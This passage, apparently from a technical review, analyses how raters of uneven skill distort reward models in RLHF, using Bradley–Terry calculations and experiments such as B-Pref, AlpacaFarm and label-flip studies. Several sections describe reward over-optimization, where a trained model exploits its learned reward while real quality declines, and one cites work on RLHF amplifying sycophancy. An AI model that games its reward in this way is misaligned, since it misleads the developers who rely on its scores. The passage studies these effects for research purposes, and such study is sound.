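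The paper's headline claim is that filtering out highly inconsistent people reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of people also gave ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half's. The paper presents this difference as the effect of filtering, but if the halves are equally large, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only half that, about 6.6 points.

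The source of the 18.6% is also unclear. In the simulation described in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five people and took the majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as "harmful". Panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. A random split would probably reverse some close verdicts too, so consistency may not explain all 17 reversals.

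The ratio has a weakness, because it counts variation within a theme as inconsistency even when the prompts differ in severity. A strict rater who gives 100 to every prompt about self-harm would have a ratio of zero for that theme. A rater who distinguishes a request for safety advice from a request for instructions would have a higher ratio, even if they would give exactly the same ratings a month later. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

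The filtered labels may be steadier, but nobody has shown that they are better. PluriHarms has no correct harm ratings to check them against, so a stricter verdict could be either a mistake or a correction. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered labels, and they say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting would improve one.

The analysis suggests that the theme matters more than the person. Age, education, political views and other traits predicted very little of the variation in the ratio. Theme accounted for about 51% of the variance those traits left unexplained, and the individual for about 11%. Some themes may have had high ratios simply because their prompts ranged from mild to extreme. The remaining 37% would include any tendency for different people to be consistent on different themes, which is where differences in expertise would appear.

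### When teachers cannot skip a question

Uneven expertise does less damage if teachers can skip questions they don't understand. In December 2024, TechCrunch, which had seen the internal guidance, reported that Google had restricted this option for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm whose workers evaluate the Gemini models. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives the old and new wording. Contractors could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new guidance, they "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", but should rate the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the field. They could still skip prompts that lacked important information or contained harmful material requiring special consent.

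Suppose half of the questions given to the nurse and the programmer are about drugs and half are about databases. If each teacher can skip the other's subject, 95% of their labels will be correct, compared with 75% if neither can skip anything. A note saying "not my field" could help identify the less reliable labels, but the usual loss doesn't take such notes into account.

Google told Engadget that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help to measure, in aggregate, how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were to judge only what they understood. If the ratings have no other use, the guideline is evidence of how Google evaluates its models, not of how it trains a reward model. Asking a nurse about the layout of a programming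 answer is reasonable if the form records layout separately, but a nurse who must also give one overall verdict may base it on layout.

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, a later account by the sociologist Casilli (2025), carries a Guardian report on the people who rate Google's AI. Their work is much closer to preference labelling. One worker, who joined GlobalLogic in spring 2024 and had worked on Gemini, was shown a prompt and two responses, chose the one that better fitted the guidelines, and rated it for violations. Another rater began to doubt the quality of her work as the constraints on it tightened. The report also cites a May 2023 letter to the US Congress in which a contractor for Appen, another supplier of raters, warned that the pace of work would make Google's Bard chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous".

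Some evidence suggests that time matters. In the 2020 summarization study, researchers agreed with each other far more often after discussing the comparisons, though discussion can also persuade people of the same mistake. We can't tell from the raters' testimony how many labels a faster pace spoiled, since people who speak to a reporter or write to Congress may have had worse experiences than their colleagues. To measure the effect, a company would have to give the same comparisons to similar raters under different time limits and check their labels against experts' labels.

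Raters may also save time by asking a language model. Shvets cites a 2023 study in which 33% to 46% of crowd workers used language models for writing tasks. That figure may not apply to comparisons, which take less effort than writing, and it predates today's models. If raters do use language models to compare answers, their labels could become more consistent without becoming more accurate. In Shvets's own experiment, language models named the parts of myths more consistently than the human expert did when repeating the task, with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.85 compared with 0.17 to 0.29. However, the models repeated the task almost immediately, while the expert waited weeks or months. A developer who kept only the most consistent raters might therefore be selecting those who used a language model.

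## Why does uneven reliability distort the reward function instead of averaging out?

Collecting more labels gives a more precise figure for the share of teachers who prefer one output to another. Training then converts that share into a reward gap, and the conversion is where averaging fails. If a share p of labels favours A over B and the developers have fixed β at 1, the reward gap that fits the labels is the logarithm of the odds:

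$$\hat r(A) - \hat r(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the true gap is 1 and half the labels come from a teacher with β = 4, who is right 98% of the time, and half from a teacher with β = 0.2, who is right 55% of the time. A model trained only on the first teacher's labels would learn a gap of 4, and one trained only on the second's would learn 0.2. The average of these is 2.1, but the pooled labels are 76.6% correct, so a model trained on all of them would learn a gap of 1.19. More labels in the same proportions would only make that estimate of 1.19 more precise.

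### One β for everyone

A β that all teachers share on every question only rescales the learned reward. The scale still matters when developers penalize a language model for drifting from its starting version. According to Liu and colleagues, training then multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. Halving all the rewards therefore has the same effect as doubling τ. If two answers start out equally likely, τ is 1 and their true rewards differ by 1, the model trained on the true rewards picks the better answer 73% of the time. If the learned rewards shrink all gaps by half, it picks the better answer 62% of the time. Developers can correct this by halving τ.

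Even this result depends on how teachers err. A fixed β implies that mistakes disappear as the gap in reward grows, but someone who presses the wrong key does so just as often when the better answer is obvious. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an older model, Crowd-BT, that fits such slips better. In Crowd-BT, a teacher follows the true rewards with a fixed probability and the reversed rewards otherwise. If every teacher reverses 20% of the time, true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 look like 0.57, 0.99 and 1.32, and no gap can look larger than 1.39. Large gaps therefore shrink more than small ones even when all teachers are equally reliable.

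### Good and poor judges in one dataset

Suppose outputs A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the teachers with β = 4 and β = 0.2 each label half of each pair's comparisons. The gap inferred from their combined labels is 1.19 between neighbours but only 1.38 between A and C, where the true gap is 2. It grows so little because the teacher with β = 4 was already nearly always right about neighbours, and the teacher with β = 0.2 is only slightly more accurate on A and C. No set of scores can match these labels, because if A is 1.19 above B and B is 1.19 above C, A must be 2.38 above C.

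With equally many comparisons of each pair, training produces compromise scores of 1.78 for A, 0.89 for B and 0 for C. The reward model then predicts that 71% of labels will favour A over B, when 77% do, and that 86% will favour A over C, when 80% do. These errors would remain with unlimited data. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, that a mixture of Bradley–Terry teachers need not fit any single Bradley–Terry model.

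The order of the outputs is still correct. Adapting work by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, they show that with unlimited labels, the learned order matches the normalized Borda count, which is the probability that a random teacher prefers an output to an alternative drawn at random from the dataset. Raising an output's true reward increases its chance of winning with any teacher whose β is positive, so the better output always has the higher count. This argument requires that the same mix of teachers judges every pair, that all outputs face the same range of alternatives, and that the reward model can give each output its own score.

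Suppose a scheduling rule assigns every comparison involving A to the poor judge and only comparisons between B and C to the good one. Each pair still appears equally often.

| Output | True reward | Learned, teachers assigned at random | Learned, poor judge sees every pair with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.78 | 1.12 |
| B | 1 | 0.89 | 1.56 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B gets a higher learned reward than A, even though A is better and most labels favour the better output in all three pairs. A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, an average of 57%. B wins 45% of its comparisons with A but 98% of those with C, an average of 72%. The usual loss function attributes B's large margin over C to B's quality, but the margin is that large because a good judge labelled the pair.

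A developer could create this pattern by accident. If whoever is free judges long technical answers while experienced staff judge short ones, a reward model may learn that good technical answers are only slightly better than bad ones. Random assignment prevents this, but it also prevents the developer from sending difficult comparisons to the people who can judge them. A developer who sends comparisons to specialists therefore needs a loss that accounts for who judged each one.

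### Reliability that changes with the subtask

Random assignment cannot help if all the teachers are better at judging one quality than another. Let the true reward of an answer be

$$r = 2 \times \text{correctness} + 1 \times \text{style}$$

where each quality is either 0 or 1. Suppose that every teacher has β = 0.5 when two answers differ only in correctness, which is hard to check, and β = 2 when they differ only in style.

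Liu and colleagues describe reward learning with a weighted sum of this kind as a logistic regression on the differences between answers. Each comparison is therefore evidence about the weight of whichever quality differs between the two answers. Multiplying correctness's weight of 2 by 0.5 gives a learned weight of 1, and multiplying style's weight of 1 by 2 gives a learned weight of 2, so the learned reward function weights style above correctness.

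A plain right answer has a true reward of 2 and a polished wrong one has a true reward of 1, but the reward model gives the right answer 1 and the wrong one 2. The teachers' choices caused this reversal even though they picked the better answer most of the time, in 73% of comparisons on correctness and 88% of those on style. Because the reward model's β is fixed at 1, it fits the higher percentage by giving style a larger reward, as if the teachers cared more about style.

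The developers could also ask teachers to compare the plain right answer directly with the polished wrong one. Suppose that teachers have β = 1 on this question and so choose the right answer 73% of the time. No pair of weights now fits all three kinds of comparison, and the result depends on how many of each kind the dataset contains:

| Direct comparisons, as a share of all labels | Weight of correctness | Weight of style |
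|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14% | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| One third | 1.68 | 1.20 |
| (True reward) | 2.00 | 1.00 |

With equal numbers of the three kinds, the right answer again scores higher, but correctness counts for only 1.4 times as much as style instead of twice as much. The reward model can therefore misrank answers that are partly right or partly polished. An answer with 60% of the possible correctness and no polish should score higher than a fully polished wrong one, 1.2 to 1, but under the learned weights it scores lower, 1.01 to 1.20.

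The assumption that teachers do better than chance in the direct comparison may also be too optimistic. Teachers who barely notice errors but see polish clearly may give errors a weight of 1 and polish a weight of 2. They would then choose the right answer only 27% of the time, which corresponds to a β-function value of −1 for that pair. Those weights would fit all the labels perfectly, so the developers would find no inconsistency that could reveal the problem.

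The mix of teachers can distort rewards in a similar way. The nurse from earlier has β = 3 on drug doses and 0.2 on database queries, and the programmer has the reverse. If equal numbers of each label everything, the reward model learns a gap of 1.10 in both subjects when the true gap is 1. If four in five teachers are nurses, it learns a gap of 1.92 for drug doses and 0.53 for databases. With τ = 1, reinforcement learning would then multiply the odds of the better answer by 6.8 for drug doses and 1.7 for databases, whereas the true rewards would multiply them by 2.7 in both. The reward model still ranks the answers to each question correctly, but the trained model improves far more in the subject that most of its teachers know.

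### When most labels are wrong

If teachers choose the worse output more than half the time, collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. When each label on a pair has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 11 labels is right 75% of the time and the majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. When each label has a 40% chance, those figures fall to 25% and 2%. A reward model trained on the 40% labels learns to give the worse output a higher reward, and a larger dataset makes that result more certain.

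*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the related argument that a systematic bias among a small group of distressed raters can survive aggregation and enter the learned reward, even at the scale of RLHF. This is particularly so when raters share working conditions that push their judgements in the same direction. The paper uses illustrative parameter values, so it establishes a possible mechanism but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

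Mixing good judges with people who are usually wrong can also produce preferences that form a cycle. Take the outputs A, B and C again, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and suppose 40% of teachers have β = 4 and 60% have β = −1. A beats B in 55% of labels, and B beats C in 55%. But C beats A in 53%, because under the formula a teacher with a negative β makes more mistakes as the gap grows. The fitted scores are nearly equal, with A only 0.07 above C instead of 2. Researchers often attribute such cycles to people weighing different attributes in different comparisons, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) does, but in this example all the teachers judge by the same reward.

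When preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted reward can contradict the general tendency of the labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers in two groups. The average log odds of the comparisons between groups favour the first group, yet the best-fitting reward gives that group the lower mean score. The preferences are contrived, with one answer beating a second 98% of the time, the second beating a third 94% of the time, and the third beating the first. The example therefore proves that such a reversal is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

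A learner that estimates each teacher's β can, in principle, learn from a teacher who is reliably wrong. A teacher with β = −1 provides as much information as one with β = 1 if the learner reverses the labels. But reversing the sign of every reward and every teacher's β leaves the probability of the labels unchanged. The learner therefore needs some basis other than the labels for treating most teachers as right, such as a set of questions with known answers.

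### From differences in skill to differences in values

Shirali and colleagues developed their theory for people who want different things. They divide the population into types, each with its own reward function, and ask what happens when a learner treats everyone as one person. Their results on mixtures of types also apply to teachers who share a reward r but have different constant βs, because a teacher with β = 4 behaves exactly like a Bradley–Terry teacher whose reward is 4r. However, constant βs alone don't produce the more dramatic reversals in their examples, since the rescaled rewards all rank the outputs identically.

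In one example, two equally common types of teacher score three responses. The first type gives them 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. If the third response makes up 2% of the alternatives in the dataset, the learned order puts the second response above the first. If it makes up 4%, that order reverses, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences.

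Noise alone can have the same effect. When all three responses are equally common, the learned order puts the first response above the second. If both types become noisier, and every β falls from 1 to 0.5, the order reverses. A uniform change in reliability is harmless when teachers share a reward, as shown above, but it can distort the learned reward when their values also differ.

To see how often real opinions are this finely balanced, Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of political groups from 1,519 questions in 19 Pew surveys. Varying how often each option appeared as an alternative changed the learned ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top choice for 136. These rewards come from a model fitted to survey answers, and the groups differ in opinion rather than skill, so the 20% does not apply to disagreements about facts.

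Another of their examples can be adapted to show the effect of expertise. Ninety per cent of people slightly prefer a second answer to a first, scoring the second 1 and the first 0.5. The other 10% find the second answer offensive and score it −10. The second answer wins 56% of the labels, and a standard reward model ranks it higher. Suppose instead that the second answer contains a dangerous dosage error that only a tenth of the teachers can recognize. The labels and the learned reward would be the same.

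The right remedy depends on which of the two stories is true. Shirali and colleagues take the average reward across types as the natural goal for a single system, since under their assumptions only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives a consistent ranking, and unequal weights would need a justification. If the disagreement is about facts, unequal weights are justified because the specialists are right. Averaging would still rank the first answer higher here, because the specialists score the dangerous answer −10, but it would not if they scored it −3.

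### What it would take to recover the average

Shirali and colleagues prove that, under any continuous model of choice, no algorithm can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a similar result by Qin and colleagues, that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden types of annotator, though rankings of three or more responses might. In both cases, the remedy is to learn more about the same person's preferences than a single comparison reveals.

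Shirali and colleagues show what a small amount of such information can do. If each label is linked to another from the same person, the learner can estimate how much the reward gap varies between people and correct for it. Write σ for the logistic curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), Δ for the gap as one teacher perceives it (here, β times the true gap) and Δ̄ for its average over teachers. Then

$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

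The standard method keeps only the first term. For a positive average gap, the second derivative σ″ is negative, so variation between teachers lowers the share of correct labels towards 50%. For the teachers with β = 4 and β = 0.2 and a true gap of 1, the first term gives 89% and the correction lowers it to 75%, close to the actual 77%. For a true gap of 2, the first term gives 99% and the correction lowers it to 88%, well above the actual 80%. The approximation is most accurate when teachers differ moderately, which is also when the distortion is smallest.

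With more information, the learner can remove the distortion entirely. Suppose that one teacher of each type labels every pair, independently, and the learner keeps only the pairs on which they all agree. For teachers who share a reward, the odds that the unanimous choice is A are

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } A)}{P(\text{all choose } B)} = e^{(\beta_1 + \beta_2 + \dots + \beta_n)\,(r(A) - r(B))}$$

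If the learner keeps only the pairs on which both teachers agree, the true reward gaps are all multiplied by the sum of the βs. This sum is constant, so the rescaling is harmless. For β = 4 and β = 0.2, true gaps of 1 and 2 become exactly 4.2 and 8.4. However, the two teachers disagree on 45% of pairs with a gap of 1, and the learner discards those. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of teacher, any method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons must discard every disagreement to find the right answer with unlimited data. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging them avoids discarding this data, but requires more computation and storage.

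They tested the unanimous method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on a relabelled set of chatbot conversations. Three simulated types preferred long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. To create the unanimous labels, the researchers resampled the three types' choices on each pair until they agreed. Human teachers would have to supply all the discarded labels too, and the comparison doesn't account for this extra work, which is the method's main drawback.

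Unanimity also doesn't correct weaknesses that teachers share. If every teacher has β = 0.5 on correctness and β = 2 on style, the βs summed across teachers have the same ratio, so style still receives twice the weight of correctness in the example above.

### How accurate does the model of the teacher have to be?

A developer will never know every teacher's β-function exactly, so it matters whether small errors in modelling the teachers cause only small errors in the learned reward. Most of the theory on this question concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations of behaviour instead of comparisons.

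Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, when actions are continuous, a demonstrator can behave almost exactly as the learner assumes and still cause a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof places the small deviations on exactly the actions that appear in the dataset, which the researchers consider unlikely in practice. They also prove that if both the real and the assumed behaviour are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, the expected squared error in those parameters is at most a constant times the error in the human model. Improving the model therefore lowers this bound. In simulated grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward, and data from human players supported this conclusion.

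The encouraging theorem doesn't cover anonymous labels from a mix of teachers. It requires log-concavity, which means that each additional unit of reward must raise the logarithm of an output's chance of winning by less than the unit before. Pooled labels from the teachers with β = 4 and β = 0.2 violate this condition. The logarithm rises at a rate of about 0.13 per unit of reward when an output is 3 units worse than its rival, but at a rate of 1.05 when the two are equal. This removes the theorem's guarantee but does not prove that the error is large.

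Limiting the size of the error in the model of the teacher doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. In the example of correctness and style, the true weights with β = 1 predict that teachers will be right 88% of the time on correctness and 73% on style. They are actually right 73% of the time on correctness and 88% on style. This error of 15 percentage points was enough to put the polished wrong answer first.

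Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner can assume the wrong constant β for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and still rank all possible policies (rules for choosing actions) correctly, but no other kind of mistake about the demonstrator is guaranteed to preserve that ranking. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the theorem and allows β to depend on the reward function as a whole, though β is still a single number for any given reward function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) confirms that a wrong β is harmless but a wrong discount rate (how much the demonstrator values later rewards) is not.

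Finding only the best policy is easier. Skalse and Abate prove that the learner succeeds as long as the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. β can therefore vary between situations, provided it stays positive. This is compatible with the reversals above because their learner has different information from a reward model. Its data show how often the demonstrator chooses each action when all of them are available, and it can assign any reward to any action. A reward model is trained on comparisons of two outputs at a time, possibly judged by different people, and must often use the same weights for answers that nobody compared. The theorems also assume unlimited data and cover only exact recovery of the ranking or best policy, so they do not show how bad a slightly wrong result would be.

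Not knowing a teacher's weaknesses can reduce the accuracy of reward learning more than the weaknesses themselves do. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that a learner that knew how a person was irrational sometimes inferred the reward better than it would have from a rational person. When the learner instead assumed Boltzmann rationality, its accuracy fell by much more than it varied between kinds of irrationality.

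If developers must guess a single β, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* recommends guessing low. Under the true reward, the probability the learner assigns to a teacher's mistake falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For a reward gap of 1, it is 27% at β = 1, 5% at β = 3 and less than 0.01% at β = 10. A learner that overestimates β can therefore rule out the true reward after one mistake. Underestimating β leaves the learner less certain than it could be, but if the teacher never errs, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any assumed β.

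This asymmetry is compatible with the earlier finding that a wrong constant β only rescales the reward. In that case, the learner had unlimited labels and could rescale its rewards to compensate. In the simulations behind the recommendation, it could not compensate freely because it had five pieces of feedback and chose among 1,000 candidate rewards on a fixed scale. Estimating β from 20 calibration questions, on which the simulated person pursued a known reward, gave much better results than assuming β = 1 when the person was very noisy. It also helped with some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but not with excessive optimism. In a study with seven people, estimating β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult, but not with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

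All of these experiments used one β for each type of feedback. Lowering β treats every comparison as equally less reliable, so it cannot correct an imbalance between subtasks. In the example of correctness and style, assuming β = 0.5 instead of 1 would double both learned weights, from 1 and 2 to 2 and 4, and leave their ratio unchanged.

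## What happens in experiments with simulated teachers of unequal skill?

The reversals in the previous section come from calculations about invented teachers. To measure the harm to a trained system, researchers have to compare the reward it learned with the reward its teachers had in mind, which nobody can look up. Many researchers therefore write the true reward themselves and use a program as the teacher. The program compares the true rewards of two outputs, gives the wrong answer as often as the researchers specify, and passes only its labels to the learner. After training, the researchers measure the system's performance by the true reward. The drawback is that simulated teachers make only the kinds of mistakes their designers thought of.

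*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark in which simulated teachers compare short clips of a simulated robot's behaviour. An "oracle" always picks the clip with the higher total reward, and five other teachers each differ from it in one way. One follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and another reverses 10% of its choices at random. Of the remaining three, one gives more weight to the end of a clip, one skips pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour, and one rates clips with similar total rewards as equal.

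Two learning algorithms did fairly well with the oracle and with the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did poorly with the two teachers that gave wrong labels. On a task with a four-legged robot, skipping and declaring ties worked even better than the oracle's perfect labels, perhaps because the oracle must choose a winner even when two clips are almost equally good. Each training run had only one teacher, so these results show the harm from unreliable labels but not from differences between teachers.

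### Four specialists

Daniels-Koch and Freedman extended the benchmark to four teachers, each with a different specialty. They trained the robot with PEBBLE, one of the two algorithms that Lee and colleagues had tested. In PEBBLE, the robot first explores without reward, so that teachers will have varied behaviour to compare. Training then cycles through collecting labels, updating the reward model and training the robot on it. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for everything the robot has done. A wrong label can therefore distort the reward model and change which behaviour the teachers see next.

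Each teacher i has a β-function shaped like a bell curve:

$$\beta_i(A,B) = e^{-\lVert b\,([g(A),\,g(B)] - c_i)\rVert^2}$$

Here g(A) and g(B) are numerical summaries of the two clips, cᵢ is the pair of summaries that teacher i judges best, and b sets how quickly the teacher's skill declines away from that point. β is 1 at the centre of a teacher's specialty and approaches 0 far from it. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but describes the function as Gaussian, which requires one.)

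For example, suppose g is a robot's walking speed on a scale from 0 to 1, the four teachers specialize in speeds of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and b is 4. Two clips show the robot walking at 0.125, and the one with better posture has a reward 3 higher. The specialist in 0.125 has β = 1 and picks the better clip 95% of the time. The specialist in 0.375 has β = 0.14 and picks it 60% of the time, and the other two are guessing. A teacher drawn at random is right 64% of the time.

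The researchers trained PEBBLE on two tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart (cartpole) and making a two-legged robot walk (walker). In one condition, a randomly chosen teacher answered each comparison. In the others, the teacher with the highest β for that comparison always answered. A real developer could not do this without first estimating who is expert in what. The table gives the mean final score, out of a maximum of 1,000, and the standard deviation over five runs.

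| Who answers | How the learner picks comparisons | Cartpole | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random teacher | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert teacher | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert teacher | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert teacher | Hybrid | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

In the "disagreement" method, the learner trains several reward models and asks about pairs on which their predictions differ. With this method, always asking the most expert teacher raised the walker score by 631 points, with a standard error of about 93 (t = 6.8), so chance is a very unlikely explanation. On cartpole, the gain was 360 points, with a standard error of about 213 (t = 1.7). If the choice of teacher made no difference, five runs per condition would still produce a gap this large about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 130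 points to a gain of 850. Daniels-Koch and Freedman describe the improvement as significant in both tasks, but only the walker result supports that.

### Comparisons that no teacher judges well

Choosing the best teacher doesn't help when all four are poor at judging a comparison. In the walking example, suppose one clip shows a speed of 0.125 and the other 0.875. The highest β among the four teachers is then about 0.007, so even with a reward gap of 3, the best teacher is right only 50.5% of the time. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call such comparisons inter-domain queries because they fall between the teachers' specialties.

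These labels mislead a learner that assumes a fixed β. Under that assumption, an even split between two clips implies that their rewards are equal, so training pushes the scores of slow and fast walking together. Comparisons between neighbouring speeds counteract this, because the best teacher has a β of 0.37 for speeds of 0.125 and 0.375, and a chain of such comparisons can link slow walking to fast.

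The researchers tried to avoid inter-domain queries by selecting pairs of clips with similar summaries. On cartpole, this "similarity" method gave an early boost that later faded, possibly because the learner gains little information from comparing very similar clips. They then tried a "hybrid" method that favours pairs on which the reward models disagree but whose summaries are similar. It had the highest average on cartpole, while the similarity method had the highest on walker. However, no difference between these methods and plain disagreement sampling exceeds 1.4 standard errors, so five runs are too few to determine which method is best.

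The bell-shaped β-function may also exaggerate the problem. It makes very different clips the hardest to compare, even though anyone can see that walking is better than falling over. Inter-domain queries are probably less common with language models, because both answers usually respond to the same prompt. They could still arise when a prompt combines subjects. For example, the nurse and the programmer might both be unable to judge answers to a request to design a database of drug interactions.

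### Is the problem unevenness or just bad labels?

Always asking the most expert teacher ends the mixture of good and poor judges, but it also makes the labels much more accurate, raising accuracy from 64% to 95% in the walking example. The walker result could therefore come entirely from the reduction in errors.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman's choice of b also favours the expert condition. They found a constant β at which a single teacher could reliably train a nearly optimal robot, then made the specialties wide enough that, for any clip, some teacher would have at least that β when comparing it with a similar clip. Inter-domain queries were the main remaining obstacle. The experiment shows how much a learner can gain from knowing whom to ask, at least on walker. To isolate the effect of unevenness, the researchers would also have needed to test four equally mediocre teachers who made as many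 errors in total as the randomly chosen specialists.

In one version of that test, unequal skill should make no difference. If half the teachers never err, half reverse 40% of their choices at random, and the developers assign teachers to pairs at random, each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, just as if every teacher reversed 20%. A learner without a record of who gave each label cannot distinguish the two cases. Unequal skill can distort such a learner's reward only when error rates also vary between comparisons, because of their subject, their reward gap or the way developers assign teachers. The best test would therefore keep the total number of errors constant and vary which comparisons they affect.

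### A simulated crowd of annotators

No formula gives the true reward of an essay or a recipe, so language model researchers need a substitute. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses scores from an existing "golden" reward model as the true rewards. Its simulated annotators choose between answers using the Boltzmann formula, all with the same β (usually 1).

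Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, simulated a more varied crowd by prompting commercial language models to compare answers. Of their 13 simulated annotators, five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in format, in the number of examples and in how many pairs the model judged at once. One prompt also told the model to prefer long answers, and another to prefer short ones. To imitate how individual people judge inconsistently, the researchers replaced half of the annotators' choices with coin tosses, which reversed 25% of all choices.

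The measure of variability was how often one label contradicted the majority of three others for the same pair. The rate was 35% for human crowdworkers, 26% for the pool without coin tosses and 43% with them. A single GPT-4 prompt contradicted its own majority only 10% of the time. It also agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers at least 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. The pool agreed with people 65% of the time without the coin tosses, and adding them would have lowered this to about 58%.

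The researchers then trained reward models on about 10,000 comparisons from each source and optimized a small language model, LLaMA 7B, against them. With human labels, the model's answers improved at first and then got worse even as its learned reward kept rising, a problem called over-optimization. The same thing happened with labels from the noisy pool, but not with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. A developer who relied on the single-prompt results would have concluded that optimization could safely continue for much longer.

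An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that the random flips cause the over-optimization, rather than differences between annotators. Dubois and colleagues tested the annotator pool and the single annotator prompt, each with and without flips, by generating many answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest learned reward.

| Source of labels | No flips | 25% flips |
|---|---|---|
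| Single GPT-4 prompt | Kept improving | Over-optimization |
| Pool of 13 annotators | Kept improving | Strongest over-optimization |

A single annotator with random errors was enough to cause over-optimization, whereas using thirteen different annotators did not cause it alone. Differences between annotators may have made it worse, but most of the effect came from errors that were equally likely on every comparison. The researchers chose a flip rate of 25% because it was the lowest they tried that produced over-optimization (17.5% did not), so the pool's resemblance to human annotators is partly a result of the design.

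With unlimited labels, random flips at a constant rate below 50% would leave the learned order of the answers unchanged. They do harm in a limited dataset because they hide the teachers' real preferences. If flips reverse a share ε of labels, they shrink the difference between the observed share of votes and 50% by a factor of 1 − 2ε. To measure a preference equally precisely, the learner then needs at least

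$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

times as many labels. At 25% flips, that is four times as many, so 10,000 noisy labels are worth at most 2,500 clean ones. A less precise reward model gives optimization more mistakes to exploit. More labels should reduce this kind of error, unlike the distortions in the previous section.

Dubois and colleagues hypothesize that over-optimization was so strong with human labels partly because those labels vary. The comparison with GPT-4 is not a clean test of this, because the same GPT-4 prompt was used to label the training data and to evaluate the results. If that prompt produced an odd preference, training could exploit it and the evaluation would count the result as an improvement. A more direct test would collect several human labels for each pair, then train one reward model on a randomly chosen label for each pair and another on the majority choice.

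When crowdworkers judged the trained models, the variability of the labels did not predict which source was best. The crowdworkers preferred the original model's answers to Davinci003's 44% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the noisy pool's labels left that figure almost unchanged at 43%, while training on the single GPT-4 prompt's labels raised it to 50%. Human labels varied far more than GPT-4's but raised it the most, to 55%, presumably because they reflected what the human judges wanted.

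### How much damage do random flips do?

More recent experiments usually start with human preference labels and reverse some at random. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, using one dataset of conversations and one of summaries of Reddit posts. They used the labels either to train a reward model, which then picked the best of 20 answers, or for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-5 compared the resulting answers with answers from the same language model before preference training. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the new answers, so 50% means no improvement.

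| Language model and task | Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, conversation | Reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | Reward model | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, conversation | Reward model | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | Reward model | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, conversation | DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
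| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, conversation | DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | DPO | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

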